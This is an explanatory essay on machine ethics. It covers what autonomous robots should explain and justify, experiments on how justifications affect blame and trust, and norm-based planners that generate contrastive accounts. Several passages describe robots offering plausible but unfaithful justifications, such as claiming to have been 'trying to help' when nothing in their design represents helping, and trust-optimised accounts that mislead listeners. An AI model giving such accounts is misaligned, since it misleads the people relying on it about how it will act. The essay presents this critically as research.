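# What autonomous systems must explain and justify in medicine, driving, war and care

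## What is a morally competent machine, and what can it be asked to account for?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars, some weapons and many programs built on language models. These systems act among people, so some of their choices matter morally, such as who gets help first, who bears a risk and whose wishes count. Machine ethics studies how a machine could make such choices well. It also has to address what happens when someone asks the machine, or the people behind it, to account for a choice.

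Suppose a hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards brings a patient's painkillers twenty minutes late. It had found another patient who had fallen in a corridor, and it stayed with him until a nurse came. The patient who waited may ask how the delay happened. An answer would describe events and mechanism: the camera detected a person on the floor, the software ranked calling for help above the delivery, and the delivery went back into the queue. The patient may also ask what the robot was trying to do, and the answer is that its goal was to get a nurse to the fallen man. But the patient could accept both answers and still think it was wrong to leave someone in pain for twenty minutes. Answering "Why was that right?" requires a reason for the choice, for instance that a possible broken hip comes before a delivery that can wait.

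### The elements of moral competence

Moral competence is the set of abilities needed to act and communicate in line with moral expectations, including answering for what one did. The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz divided it into five elements in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015). The first is a system of norms, ranging from concrete instructions (don't eat with your fingers) through broader principles (be polite to the elderly) to values such as fairness. The second is a moral vocabulary, with words for norms, violations and responses to violations, such as blaming or forgiving. The other three depend on these two. Moral cognition and affect involve noticing that an event violates a norm and judging how far someone is to blame for it. Moral decision making and action involve using norms to guide choices.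 Moral communication involves criticising others and explaining or defending one's own conduct.

Affect has the weakest case for being on the list. Malle and Scheutz found no compelling evidence that moral judgement requires emotion, though they expected a coldly stated judgement to upset people. They also distinguished moral competence from moral agency, which involves consciousness, free will and other matters nobody knows how to test in a machine. Competence can come in parts and in degrees, so a machine might judge well but decide badly, or make good decisions that it can't explain to anyone.

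Giving an account (an explanation, a justification or both) draws on nearly every other part of moral competence as well as communication. The hospital robot needs some record of how it decided to have anything to report, and it needs norms to defend the delay as well as describe it. It also needs moral cognition to recognize that the delay is what needs defending, and a vocabulary that a patient shares. In *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality* (2015), Malle added that explaining one's own intentional actions requires access to one's own reasoning and accurate memory of it. Malle thought a machine could have both, but that it would be harder to put the reasoning into terms that people understand, whatever formalism the machine uses internally.

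Many machines behave safely without moral competence. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz borrowed a distinction from the philosopher James Moor. An implicit ethical agent has precautions that its designers built in, while an explicit ethical agent can itself identify and process ethical information. Scheutz's example of an implicit agent is a robot vacuum cleaner with a cat sitting on it. When the robot starts up, the cat leaps off and sprains an ankle. The robot has no representation of having hurt anything, so it cannot help explain the incident, though its makers might.

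The five elements describe what ordinary people expect of one another, and Malle and Scheutz did not offer them as a test of "true" morality. Researchers who work on language models use the term differently. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. They measure how well a model identifies morally relevant features, weights them, attaches reasons to them, reaches a coherent judgement and recognises when it lacks information, but not whether it can answer to anyone afterwards. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew the same year between moral performance, which means producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which means producing them for appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues worry about a "facsimile problem", in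 which a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the whole question as contested, but concludes that current language models lack moral competence if it also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A definition without those further requirements is enough for asking what a system can account for, provided one keeps the facsimile problem in mind.

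### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of how or why a decision came about, and it may leave open whether the decision was right. A justification is an account of why a decision was right or permissible, and it names the norm, value or principle the decision served. People confuse the two because one sentence can both explain and justify a decision, as in "it stopped because a man had fallen".

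Whether people look for reasons or causes depends partly on whether the machine chose what it did. Malle and Scheutz illustrate this with a woman called Sharon who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75 percent of people read that description alone as intentional. If they are told that she was homeless and needed a shirt, they learn her reason for stealing it. If they are told instead that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, they learn what caused her to do something she never meant to do. People expect reasons that justify an intentional violation and causes that excuse an unintentional one. In the unintentional case they also ask what the person could and should have done to prevent it. So if the hospital robot came late because its battery failed, the waiting patient should hear about the battery and what will stop it failing again.

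Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, gives the example of a driver who speeds, runs red lights and even drives on a sidewalk to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and afterwards says that saving a life came before the traffic laws. Langley calls a system explainable if it can provide the reasons for its activities on request, normative if it follows its society's norms as far as possible, and justified if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them. Langley hypothesizes that any system with the first two abilities will have the third without additional machinery, because designers can encode norms in much the same way as goals. This could fail in several ways, Langley notes, such as if norms need richer forms of explanation than goals do. The driver's defence suggests a possible difficulty, because it ranks one norm above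 several others, and a system that treats norms as fixed constraints has no such ranking to report.

### Causal, purposive and normative demands

*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) distinguishes three demands on robots that share space with people, and these correspond to the three questions about the late medicine. The causal demand is for an account of how the robot came to act. No account can list every cause, but the causes it does list have to be the real ones, and they include both the processes inside the system and the picture of the situation on which it acted. Being able to predict what a robot will do is not enough to explain why it does it. In a stock example from the philosophy of science that Arnold and colleagues use, anyone can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Causal accounts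 matter most when things go wrong. A robot that drops a cup because its gripper slipped needs a different repair from one that drops it because it misheard an instruction, even though the damage is the same.

The purposive demand is for the goal or task that the action served. People will also use the answer to predict what the machine will do next. If they learn that the hospital robot was trying to get a nurse to the fallen man, they can expect it to resume its round once the nurse arrives. Arnold and colleagues describe a robot that patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles, advising people not to litter. When a fight broke out, a distressed bystander pushed its buttons to reach the police, but the robot made no call and continued its patrol. If it had plainly stated its purpose and who had the authority to redirect it, the bystander would at least have known to look for help elsewhere.

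To meet the normative demand, a system must report the norms or social constraints it took into account. Suppose a robot with a low battery stays where it is because a child is blocking the charging station and moving might hurt the child. If the explanation omits the norm, the behaviour looks like a failure to recharge. Sometimes there is no norm to report. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waited for a crossing light on a curb cut, the ramp between sidewalk and road, and trapped a student in a wheelchair who needed to get past it. The robot was waiting for the signal so that it could cross, which is enough for the causal and purposive answers. But according to Arnold and colleagues, it had no concept of blocking somebody, so a normative answer from it would have been made up. The designers promised to change its map.

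Arnold and colleagues write that explanations citing norms become "crass and manipulative" when those norms do not actually guide the system. Their example is a robot that says it is sorry and was only trying to help, when nothing in its design represents helping. A person who hears this will expect help next time and adjust their behaviour accordingly, though nothing in the machine supports that expectation. A faithful account states what actually produced the decision. Langley makes the same distinction and rejects plausible stories that a system makes up afterwards.

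The 2021 paper calls the third demand "justificatory" in its abstract, but its body maintains that an explanation that refers to norms still describes why an act occurred and is not meant to clear the robot of blame. The concern, a fair one, is that the language of justification invites rationalising. But the patient who lay in pain asked whether the delay was right, and a description of the robot's norms does not answer that. It seems better to treat the normative demand as one part of a justification, which would first report the norm that guided the act and then defend acting on it in this case. The paper also sketches a planning algorithm meant to tie a robot's answers to the norms it actually uses.

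### Reasons that move and reasons that make right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws a distinction that helps describe what goes wrong in the manipulative case. Normative reasons favour an act and can make it right, while motivating reasons are the ones the agent acts on. A government may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, namely that the tax will reduce child obesity. If ministers impose the tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, the good reason still exists and the tax may still be a good idea, but the ministers did not act for that reason.

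Two hospital robots might both stop beside the fallen man. The first robot's software classed him as a person in need and gave that priority, while the second robot halts for any large object in its path. The same right-making reason applies to both stops, since the man needed help and stopping got it to him, but only the first robot was moved by anything like that reason. If the second robot announces that it stopped to help, it wrongly presents a right-making reason as a moving one. The hospital could still defend the outcome, or its decision to use robots that halt for obstacles, as long as it doesn't present that defence as the robot's own reason.

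Right-making reasons can also conflict. Most count only to an extent (*pro tanto*), and the patient's pain was a good reason to keep moving, so a full justification has to say why one reason outweighed the other. Philosophers also disagree about whether a mistaken belief can give someone a reason to act. In a much-discussed case, a man orders a gin and tonic and unknowingly receives a glass of petrol. Objectivists hold that he has no reason to drink it, while perspectivists hold that he does, given what he reasonably believes. The hospital robot is in the same position if it stops because it mistakes a physiotherapy patient exercising on the corridor floor for an emergency. On either view, nobody can assess the stop without knowing what the robot took the situation to be, so even a justification needs part of the causal account.

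### Four bases for moral decisions

The basis of a system is what its moral decisions rest on. Four candidates recur: norms, rules, utilities and virtues.

A norm is a community's shared expectation about what one should or should not do in a given setting. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) counts something as a norm if enough people follow it and they demand it of each other. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but adding milk is a preference, because many people do it and nobody demands it. Norms are also closely tied to settings. When the researchers asked people, in initial work, what one should do in various everyday scenes, 95 percent of the norms they mentioned applied to only one scene. To comply with a norm, on this definition, an agent must know that both conditions hold and act because they do. A robot that complied in this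 way would stop for the fallen man because people in hospitals expect that of anyone who passes by, and expect it more strongly than they expect punctual deliveries.

A rule is an explicitly written requirement or prohibition, whether or not a community already holds it. An example is "If a person is on the floor, suspend deliveries until staff arrive." The ban on theft is both a rule and a norm, but a manager can issue a rule that nobody on the ward follows, and a whole ward can expect quiet at night without a written rule. A machine that cites a norm to justify its action appeals to something the listener probably already accepts. If it cites a rule, the listener may ask who wrote it and why. Rules can also leave cases unsettled. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar, Fisher, List and colleagues point to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid harm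 to humans but give no guidance when a machine must choose between a grave harm to one person and a lesser harm to several.

A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. A system that uses utilities estimates the possible outcomes of each available action, multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. The hospital robot would need a figure for twenty minutes of pain and another for an untreated fall. Scheutz doubts that a machine will have suitable numbers for everything at stake, or could obtain them in time.

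A virtue is a settled trait of character, such as honesty or compassion, that shows in perception, motive and action. A compassionate robot, if there could be one, would be quick to notice the man on the floor, and his distress would move it to act. Malle suggests that virtues, along with reasoned choice, inspire the most trust in an agent's future conduct, presumably because they keep producing the same behaviour when circumstances change. It is far less clear what would count as a machine having a virtue than having a rule.

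Real designs mix these approaches. Malle and colleagues describe scoring a norm's strength from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed), which lets a norm-based machine do arithmetic much as a utility-based one does. Systems that learned their behaviour from data are harder to classify because nobody wrote down the basis for that behaviour. Fisher and colleagues warn that such a system may be unable to explain why the actions it chooses are moral.

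They also observe that rival moral theories often recommend the same act for different reasons. Four hospital robots, one on each basis, might all stop for the fallen man, but their faithful accounts of stopping would have little in common. This suggests that the account a machine owes depends on its basis. The domain may matter too. Arnold and colleagues note that the chess program AlphaZero plays no worse for leaving its moves unexplained and that this harms nobody, whereas a missing explanation could do harm on a ward or in the street. A patient, a pedestrian, a military commander and a person who needs help getting out of bed may each have a claim to know different things, whatever the software's basis. The account an autonomous system owes may therefore vary with its basis, with its domain (medicine, driving, war or care), or with both. If the basis settles the matter, an engineer who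 chooses utilities has already chosen what the machine will be able to explain. But if the domain settles it, designers have to start from what people need explained, which may rule some machines out. Robbins, whom Arnold and colleagues cite, argues that where people cannot accept an outcome without a direct explanation, nobody should use a black box to produce it.

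## What does a justification achieve that an explanation does not?

The hospital robot could explain to the waiting patient what delayed the painkillers, or justify the delay by saying why the fallen man came first. Researchers have tested whether this difference matters to listeners, usually by having a robot break a norm, varying what the robot says about the violation, and asking people how much they blame and trust it.

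### Blaming the act and trusting the judgement

Malle and Phillips (2023) studied moral dilemmas in which a robot might violate a norm whether it acted or held back. According to the summary in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), robots that justified themselves by normative principles kept people's trust and drew less blame, while robots that gave a correct causal explanation did not get this benefit. This suggests that people wanted more than the truth, and more than just to hear the robot say something.

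Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, followed this up with three experiments on 3,596 people. They studied conflicts between norms, where a robot can uphold one norm only by violating another and somebody is bound to disapprove. Across the experiments, justifications that named the norms and values the act upheld reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when the robot had done the opposite of what the participant thought right.

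The result among people who disagreed with the robot's decision is surprising, because justifications should do little for them if they work by persuading people that the act was right. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the particular act that broke a norm while still appreciating its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. The waiting patient could still think that twenty minutes of pain was too much, yet be content to have the same robot on the ward tomorrow.

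These two attitudes fit together because blame concerns one act and trust concerns future acts. Someone who sees a robot break a norm can't tell whether it weighed the norm and overrode it, has no representation of the norm, or malfunctioned. A justification, if the listener believes it, rules out the last two. A causal explanation leaves them open, because a robot that reorders its queue whenever it detects a shape on the floor might do the same for a dropped coat. This interpretation goes beyond what the experiments measured, but it predicts that justifications should help less when people already know which norms a robot follows, which would be easy to test.

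Not every study finds an effect. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* identified five ways of framing what a robot does: it was advancing itself, advancing others, or doing what is good, logical or normal. When people watched a robot behave in morally ambiguous ways on video, the choice of frame made no significant difference to their moral judgements or trust. When the robot was in the same room, people held it less responsible for behaviour touching on liberty and oppression if it said it was doing what is normal, but they trusted it no more. Frames like these may give too little detail, since calling an act good doesn't name the norm it served or the one it overrode. Even so, the result counts against the idea that any moral-sounding account will help.

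People can also understand a robot better without clearly trusting it more. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) compared accounts that a program generated from a robot's norms with two alternatives. Participants who read the program's accounts agreed more strongly that they understood how the robot makes decisions, and the type of account explained about 28 percent of the variance in participants' answers. Their trust in the robot to obey norms in a principled way was higher than among readers of one of the alternatives, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = .060).

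People can rate a system highly even if it doesn't justify its answers. In one experiment, people put questions to Delphi, a language model trained to answer moral questions, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They gave both versions high scores for moral competence and considered them trustworthy. But they also faulted both for giving verdicts without justifying them, and they hesitated to rely on such systems in future. The experiment can't show that justifications would have removed this hesitation, because neither version offered any.

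### When the listener pays the price

Judging a robot's choice from outside is different from being the person it put at risk. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students played two military reconnaissance missions in a simulated landscape. A virtual partner, a four-legged robot for half of them and a human soldier for the rest, led the way and warned of explosives. Midway through each mission, a device exploded a few metres ahead. In one mission the partner then said its sensor had been too weak to detect the device. In the other it said it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the participant to danger.

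Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5. After the partner admitted the error, all three ratings recovered. Benevolence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 and integrity from 3.0 to 3.8, nearly back to their original levels. After the partner gave its reason for the risky choice, the ability rating rose from 2.4 to 2.8, integrity hardly changed, and benevolence fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7. Whether the partner was a robot or a human made no difference.

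Kox and colleagues call both messages explanations, but the one about the route is also a brief justification, because in it the partner gives the purpose of the choice, speed, and concedes its drawback. The participants had themselves been instructed to be fast. The justification still did worse than an admission of failure, which seems to be a problem for Phillips and Malle. The wording may partly explain the difference, since the admission included "I failed to advise you correctly", and Kox and colleagues suspect that this worked as an apology. The recovery in perceived ability does fit the idea that people credit a robot's judgement while objecting to its act. But the participants stopped believing that the partner had their interests at heart, and they had fairly good grounds for that.

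People may regain more trust in a robot that refuses to help them if it says that it must help someone else first. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a firefighting game in which 38 people searched a burning building with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined for 30 seconds to help with a fire that the player could not put out alone. Half the players read only "I'm busy." The others read that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. Trust on a ten-point scale fell in both groups, from 8.1 to 4.3 without the reason and from 8.0 to 4.7 with it. By the end of the game, it had risen to 6.2 without the reason and 7.9 with it, a significant difference.

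The longer questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game gives weaker support. Webb and colleagues report a significant decline without the reason and a non-significant one with it, but the two declines were almost the same, at 6.4 and 5.8 points. The study also compared a justification with almost nothing, so it can't show that a causal explanation would have done worse. Still, players forgave a robot that left them for someone in danger, while the students in the military game did not forgive one that endangered them to save time. This suggests that which value a robot cites probably matters at least as much as whether it cites one.

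Compensation may be a better repair than talking. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025) compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after moral and performance failures, and recommended compensation.

### Refusing a command

A robot may also need to give its reasons before any harm occurs, when it refuses a request. This is difficult when it has several reasons. Hanson and colleagues imagine a woman who tells a robot to fetch a coworker's backpack so that she can try to break into his laptop. Fetching it would be wrong, and the robot's arms are too weak to carry it. Mentioning only its weak arms implies that a stronger robot would have helped, while mentioning only the moral objection implies that it could have carried the bag. Giving both reasons takes longer and may make the moral objection seem no more important than the practical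 one.

To find out what people prefer, the researchers showed 97 Americans videos of a small humanoid robot standing between a man or woman who was awake and a sleeper called Gabbie. The person who was awake told the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto her. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, so the wrongness of the request and its difficulty varied separately. Participants then watched four refusals and picked one:

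- a bare "I cannot do that"
- a refusal citing the norm, for example that it would cause harm to Gabbie and would be really wrong
- a refusal citing incapacity, as a 10, 50 or 100 percent chance of failing
- a refusal citing both.

Each participant judged three requests, which gave 291 choices. Participants chose the norm alone 132 times and the norm with the incapacity 126 times. They chose the incapacity alone 13 times, less often than no reason at all, which they chose 20 times. So they wanted the norm in almost nine cases out of ten and split nearly evenly on whether to add the incapacity. Neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the throw changed this, and the data favoured no effect by more than 7,000 to one.

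In their comments, participants who wanted only the norm felt that the incapacity was beside the point, and one wrote that the robot's "ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor". Those who wanted both often had practical reasons. A user who knows that the robot throws badly won't ask it to throw something away, and one who hears that the request is impossible may stop insisting. Hanson and colleagues recommend that robots always cite the norm when they refuse and add the incapacity selectively. Engineers would therefore have to make the robot check the norm before it refuses, even if a check of its motors would have been enough to stop it.

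I would put less weight on the 13 choices for incapacity alone than on the other totals.

The researchers had told participants beforehand that pushing was somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing nearly impossible, so a refusal citing incapacity told them nothing new. Participants also considered every request wrong, rating even the one involving the empty cup at 4.7 out of 7. People might respond better to a refusal citing incapacity if they didn't know the robot's strength and the norm was trivial. Onlookers' stated preferences among refusals also don't measure trust or blame.

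### When an account is worth the interruption

Explanations and justifications take time to give and to hear, and people stop listening to a machine that justifies everything. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a rule for when a robot should offer a justification. They study a treasure hunt in a maze, where drones scan the ground and recommend routes to a human player. The drones justify their routes on grounds of efficiency, not morality, but the reasoning about timing partly applies to moral justifications too.

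The rule starts from two mismatches. $D$ is the gap between the reward the system expects the player to get from its recommended plan and the reward the player expects from their own plan. $T$ is the gap between the two routes, which the system finds by adding up the squares that lie on one route but not the other, with nearby squares counting for more. The value of a justification is then

$$V = \max(\alpha D,\; \beta T,\; \gamma D + \kappa T)$$

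where the Greek letters are weights that the designers tune. The system speaks only if $V$ exceeds $C$, the cost in attention and interruption. Since it can't observe the player's plan, it assumes that the player is still following the last recommendation.

Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched recordings of the game and rated, from 1 to 5, how useful a justification would be at various moments. The ratings averaged 2.3 for justifying on every turn and 2.7 for justifying on every fourth turn. The rule produced the same number of justifications as the fixed interval, five in 21 turns, but averaged 4.2. Ten expert spectators is a small sample, but the comparison with the fixed interval suggests that the gain came from choosing the moment and not just from talking less.

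If a robot follows the rule and explains itself only when its behaviour surprises someone, it can fail to give a moral account to a person who deserves one. A patient who is used to neglect may not be surprised when the painkillers come late, so the robot would stay silent, though this patient has as much claim to a reason as anyone. A system could use the rule to decide when to volunteer an account and still answer whenever someone asks.

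The immediate effect of an account is also a poor measure of its value. When Webb's robot gave its reason as it refused, trust dropped about as far as when it gave no reason. The benefit appeared only over the following minutes.

### Trust that the robot has not earned

In Webb's game, the robot was helping someone out of the building, but the players couldn't see this. The same message would presumably have restored the same trust if there had been nobody to evacuate. These experiments show that a justification can raise trust, but the main objection to treating them as a case for justifications is that a false or empty one might raise it just as well.

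A designer who optimises for trust will select for plausible accounts, which need not be faithful. Sebo (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, describes an experiment about a tax accountant accused of deliberately filing taxes improperly. Participants trusted the accountant more after a denial that blamed office politics than after an apology. With robots, too, listeners seem to respond to how plausible an account sounds. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, examine the hidden risks and bad intentions that people imagine behind an overly generous offer. In earlier experiments, the robot justified such an offer by saying that it had eaten cookies with friends, which Lebrun and colleagues consider implausible for a robot.

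Luebbers and colleagues found that persuasion and trust can even move in opposite directions. In a second experiment, 91 people played the treasure hunt themselves and earned five cents per treasure. Some saw justifications that compared outcomes, such as the average number of treasures the new and old routes would yield. Others saw the evidence behind the recommendation, a map of where treasure was likely to be. A control group saw no justifications.

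| | Outcomes compared | Evidence shown | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move when a justification was due | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Players who saw a comparison of outcomes followed the drones' advice most but trusted the drones least. They also performed best, though only because the advice was good. Luebbers and colleagues warn that these players would probably have done much worse with incompetent drones, since a comparison of outcomes alone makes it hard to question the advice. Showing players the evidence slowed them down and left them freer to disagree.

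The students in the military game, however, lowered their opinion of the partner's benevolence after hearing its reason, so they were evidently listening to it. Kox and colleagues consider such declines useful because the aim is for trust to match what the partner is like, not to be as high as possible. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, found that nobody who got advice from the robot reported following it blindly. Those who complied gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better, and one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer". Assessing a reason on its merits gives people some protection against a bad reason, but much less against a good one that the robot did not act on.

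Trusting a system means relying on its future decisions, which depend on what causes it to act. A robot that stopped beside the fallen man because he blocked its path will roll past the next person who falls to the side of it. Some philosophers would still call this last case harmless, since they think a system can be trusted if good normative reasons support its decisions, whatever caused them. That seems right about a decision already made, but not about future ones.

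An experiment could separate deserved from undeserved trust by varying both how the robot decides and what it says. Suppose two robots give the same justification, that injured people come before deliveries, but only the first is built to act on that norm. The second always takes the shortest route. Participants watch both robots handle several cases, with or without the justification, and then decide which tasks to hand over, with their own money at stake. Suppose that without justifications they hand over 60 tasks in 100 to the first robot and 40 in 100 to the second. If justifications raise these figures to 80 and 60, people trust both robots more but are no better at telling them apart. If the figures become 80 and 30, the justifications have helped people tell the robots apart.

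A justification states a norm that people can check the robot against. If a robot has said that injured people come first and then passes one, it has contradicted itself, but the same behaviour from a silent robot would only seem odd. An experiment on justification should therefore include such a lapse and measure whether trust falls faster after a broken justification than after the same behaviour without one. If trust doesn't fall faster, listeners are treating the justification as reassurance.

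Adding a dummy justification, which cites an irrelevant norm or merely repeats that the act was right, would help show how much of the effect comes from moral vocabulary alone. It would also help to let some participants verify the claim. Webb's game would need only small changes for this. The evacuee would exist in half the games, and half the players would be able to open a camera feed.

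## How does a machine built on norms or rules account for what it did?

A robot's justification helps people predict what it will do next only if it names norms that actually guide the robot. One way to ensure this is to have the robot use a single written list of norms both to choose its actions and to answer questions about those actions. Researchers at Tufts University, including Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz, built such a system between 2019 and 2021.

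### The glasses and the watch

In their running example, a robot goes shopping for its owner at a store that sells one pair of glasses and one watch. The owner wants both but has given the robot enough money for only one. The robot can pick things up, put them down, buy them and leave, and nothing physically stops it from leaving without paying.

The researchers write the robot's rules in the Violation Enumeration Language (VEL), which extends linear temporal logic, a notation for how things should unfold over time. Linear temporal logic adds four operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G means "now and at every later step", F means "now or at some later step", and X means "at the next step". U means "until", so "p U q" requires p to stay true until q becomes true. For the hospital robot, "deliver the painkillers" would be an F statement, and "never enter an operating theatre" would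 be a G statement with a "not" inside it.

The shopping rule tells the robot to leave with as much as possible:

$$\langle o \rangle.\ \mathbf{F}(\textit{leave} \wedge \textit{holding}(o))$$

The theft rule tells it never to leave with something unpaid for:

$$\langle o \rangle.\ \mathbf{G}\neg(\textit{leave} \wedge \textit{holding}(o) \wedge \neg \textit{bought}(o))$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", and $o$ stands for any object on sale. The brackets around $o$ mean that the planning program counts the objects for which the rule fails. A robot that leaves with only the glasses breaks the shopping rule once, for the watch. If it leaves with both without paying, it follows the shopping rule but breaks the theft rule twice.

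Each rule also has a priority and a weight. The robot will break a lower-priority rule any number of times to avoid breaking a higher-priority one once. Arnold and colleagues compare this to a party guest who would never kill someone to avoid having to remember their name, however many names he might forget. Between rules of equal priority, the weights determine the trade-off. If rule A has weight 3 and rule B has weight 1, the robot will break B twice to avoid breaking A once, but will break A once to avoid breaking B four times.

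The theft rule has priority 1 and the shopping rule has priority 0, so the robot won't steal, however long its shopping list is. Weights alone could produce the same behaviour if the theft rule's weight were greater than the combined weight of everything on the list. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, keep priorities separate from weights partly because the designer may not know how many objects the shop holds, and so how large the theft rule's weight would have to be. They also want to distinguish things that are more important from things that are incomparably more important. An account of the robot's behaviour needs this distinction, because "no amount of shopping would justify theft" is a different claim from "this shopping wasn't worth a theft".

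The planner searches for the course of action that breaks the rules least. In this shop, the robot picks up the glasses, buys them and leaves, but it could equally well have bought the watch.

### Three answers to "why?"

The owner can ask the robot which rules it follows, what it did and which rules it broke. In reply to the last question, the robot admits that it did not leave with the watch, even though it could not have done better. When the owner asks why something happened, the program works through three steps:

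1. It checks whether the thing happened at all. If the owner asks "Why didn't you buy anything?", the robot answers that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether things could have gone otherwise. If the owner asks why it didn't buy everything, it answers that this was impossible.
3. If things could have gone otherwise, it finds the best alternative. It temporarily makes the alternative its most important rule, plans again, and compares the rules that the new plan would break with the ones it actually broke.

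The third step produces a contrastive explanation, which compares the act with an alternative. The owner asks why the robot did not leave with everything. The robot answers that it could have, but "that would have broken more important rules". When the owner asks how it would have done this, it describes picking up both objects, buying the watch and leaving. The owner asks which rule this would have broken, and the robot says it would have left with glasses it had not bought. When the owner asks why that would have been worse, the robot replies that taking the glasses without paying is worse than leaving without the watch.

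The robot could also have stolen both objects, but the program compares what the robot did with the least bad way of leaving with everything, which involves one theft. This makes the comparison fair, since almost any act looks good beside a bad enough alternative. The program also doesn't invent reasons. If the owner asks why the robot bought the glasses, it says that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and that it would then have bought the watch.

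These accounts are faithful in the most important sense, because the planner chooses by comparing violations and the answer gives that comparison. They don't record the search itself, since the program works out the alternative only after someone asks. They can also omit a cause the owner needs to know. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that when an alternative is impossible, the program doesn't try to find out what in the environment rules it out. Here the obstacle was the owner's budget, and an owner who hears only "impossible" may blame the robot.

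Arnold and colleagues say that such an answer can be a justification, especially where it concerns safety constraints and norms. It justifies the robot's choice to anyone who already accepts that theft is worse than an incomplete shopping trip. If the owner asks why theft is worse, the robot can report only a priority number, and the person who chose that number has to justify it.

### What readers made of the answers

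*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* reports how people rated these dialogues. The 89 participants, recruited online, each read five transcripts and, after each one, rated three statements on a five-point scale. One group read the system's own answers. Another read answers with the same content but the logic translated word for word, such as "always not leave the store and holding the glasses and not bought the glasses". A third read short handwritten answers that gave no details, for instance that the alternative would have broken more important rules.

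| Statement | Variance explained by type of answer | System's answers against literal logic | System's answers against no details |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand what the robot is trying to communicate | 25% | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| I understand how the robot makes decisions | 28% | p < .001 | p = .001 |
| I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way | 12% | p = .004 | p = .060 |

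Apart from the trust result that narrowly missed significance, the system's answers did significantly better in every comparison, and the two comparison groups did not differ significantly from each other. This is good evidence that a robot should name its rules in ordinary English. It is much weaker evidence for the three-step procedure because, as Kasenberg and colleagues caution, all three versions used the same explanation algorithm and differed mainly in wording. The study had no purely causal account for comparison. The system's answers also came in longer exchanges than the answers without details, which may have helped them.

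The method requires that every action have a single, certain result, and that the robot know this result in advance and observe everything relevant. The hospital robot would have to know that a nurse will come when it calls. If a nurse comes only nine times in ten, there is no longer a single alternative path to compare with the actual one, and a bad outcome may be due to bad luck rather than a bad choice. Arnold and colleagues leave open how a robot could explain a decision based on probabilities both accurately and in a way people understand.

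Another obstacle is that computing time grows exponentially with the number of rules. On a poster about the 2020 work, Kasenberg and colleagues called their planner "impractical for nontrivial domains". People must also phrase their questions to the robot in particular ways, and the robot has no model of what they already know.

### A taxi in a hurricane

Many robots learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. They have no list of rules to cite. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) adds a separate module to such a system. The module restricts what the system may do and explains the restriction by contrasting the available actions.

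Neufeld and van Berkel write the norms in a version of answer set programming that has operators for obligation and prohibition. The programmer supplies facts and if-then rules, and a solver works out which sets of conclusions, called answer sets, follow from them. A rule can hold by default, so that adding a fact removes a conclusion. In their example, the solver concludes that a taxi at home is safe unless the facts indicate a flood risk. Default rules suit norms well because most norms have exceptions.

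The programmer writes two kinds of norm. Constitutive norms specify what counts as what, for instance that a hurricane counts as an emergency. Regulative norms specify what to do, for instance to be at a safe place in an emergency. Before each move, the module lists what would be true if the taxi took each available action. The solver derives the obligations and prohibitions that would apply in each case, and the module counts how many of them the action would violate. It passes on only the actions with the fewest violations, and the learned system must choose one of them.

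Suppose a passenger asks the taxi to go east to a hotel during a hurricane, and it drives west towards a shelter instead. Going west violates three obligations: to be at a safe place, to be at the passenger's destination, and to head towards the destination. Going east also violates three, the first two and the obligation to head towards safety. To break the tie, the module compares the values that the norms promote. The designers have ranked Safety above Duty, so the taxi goes west.

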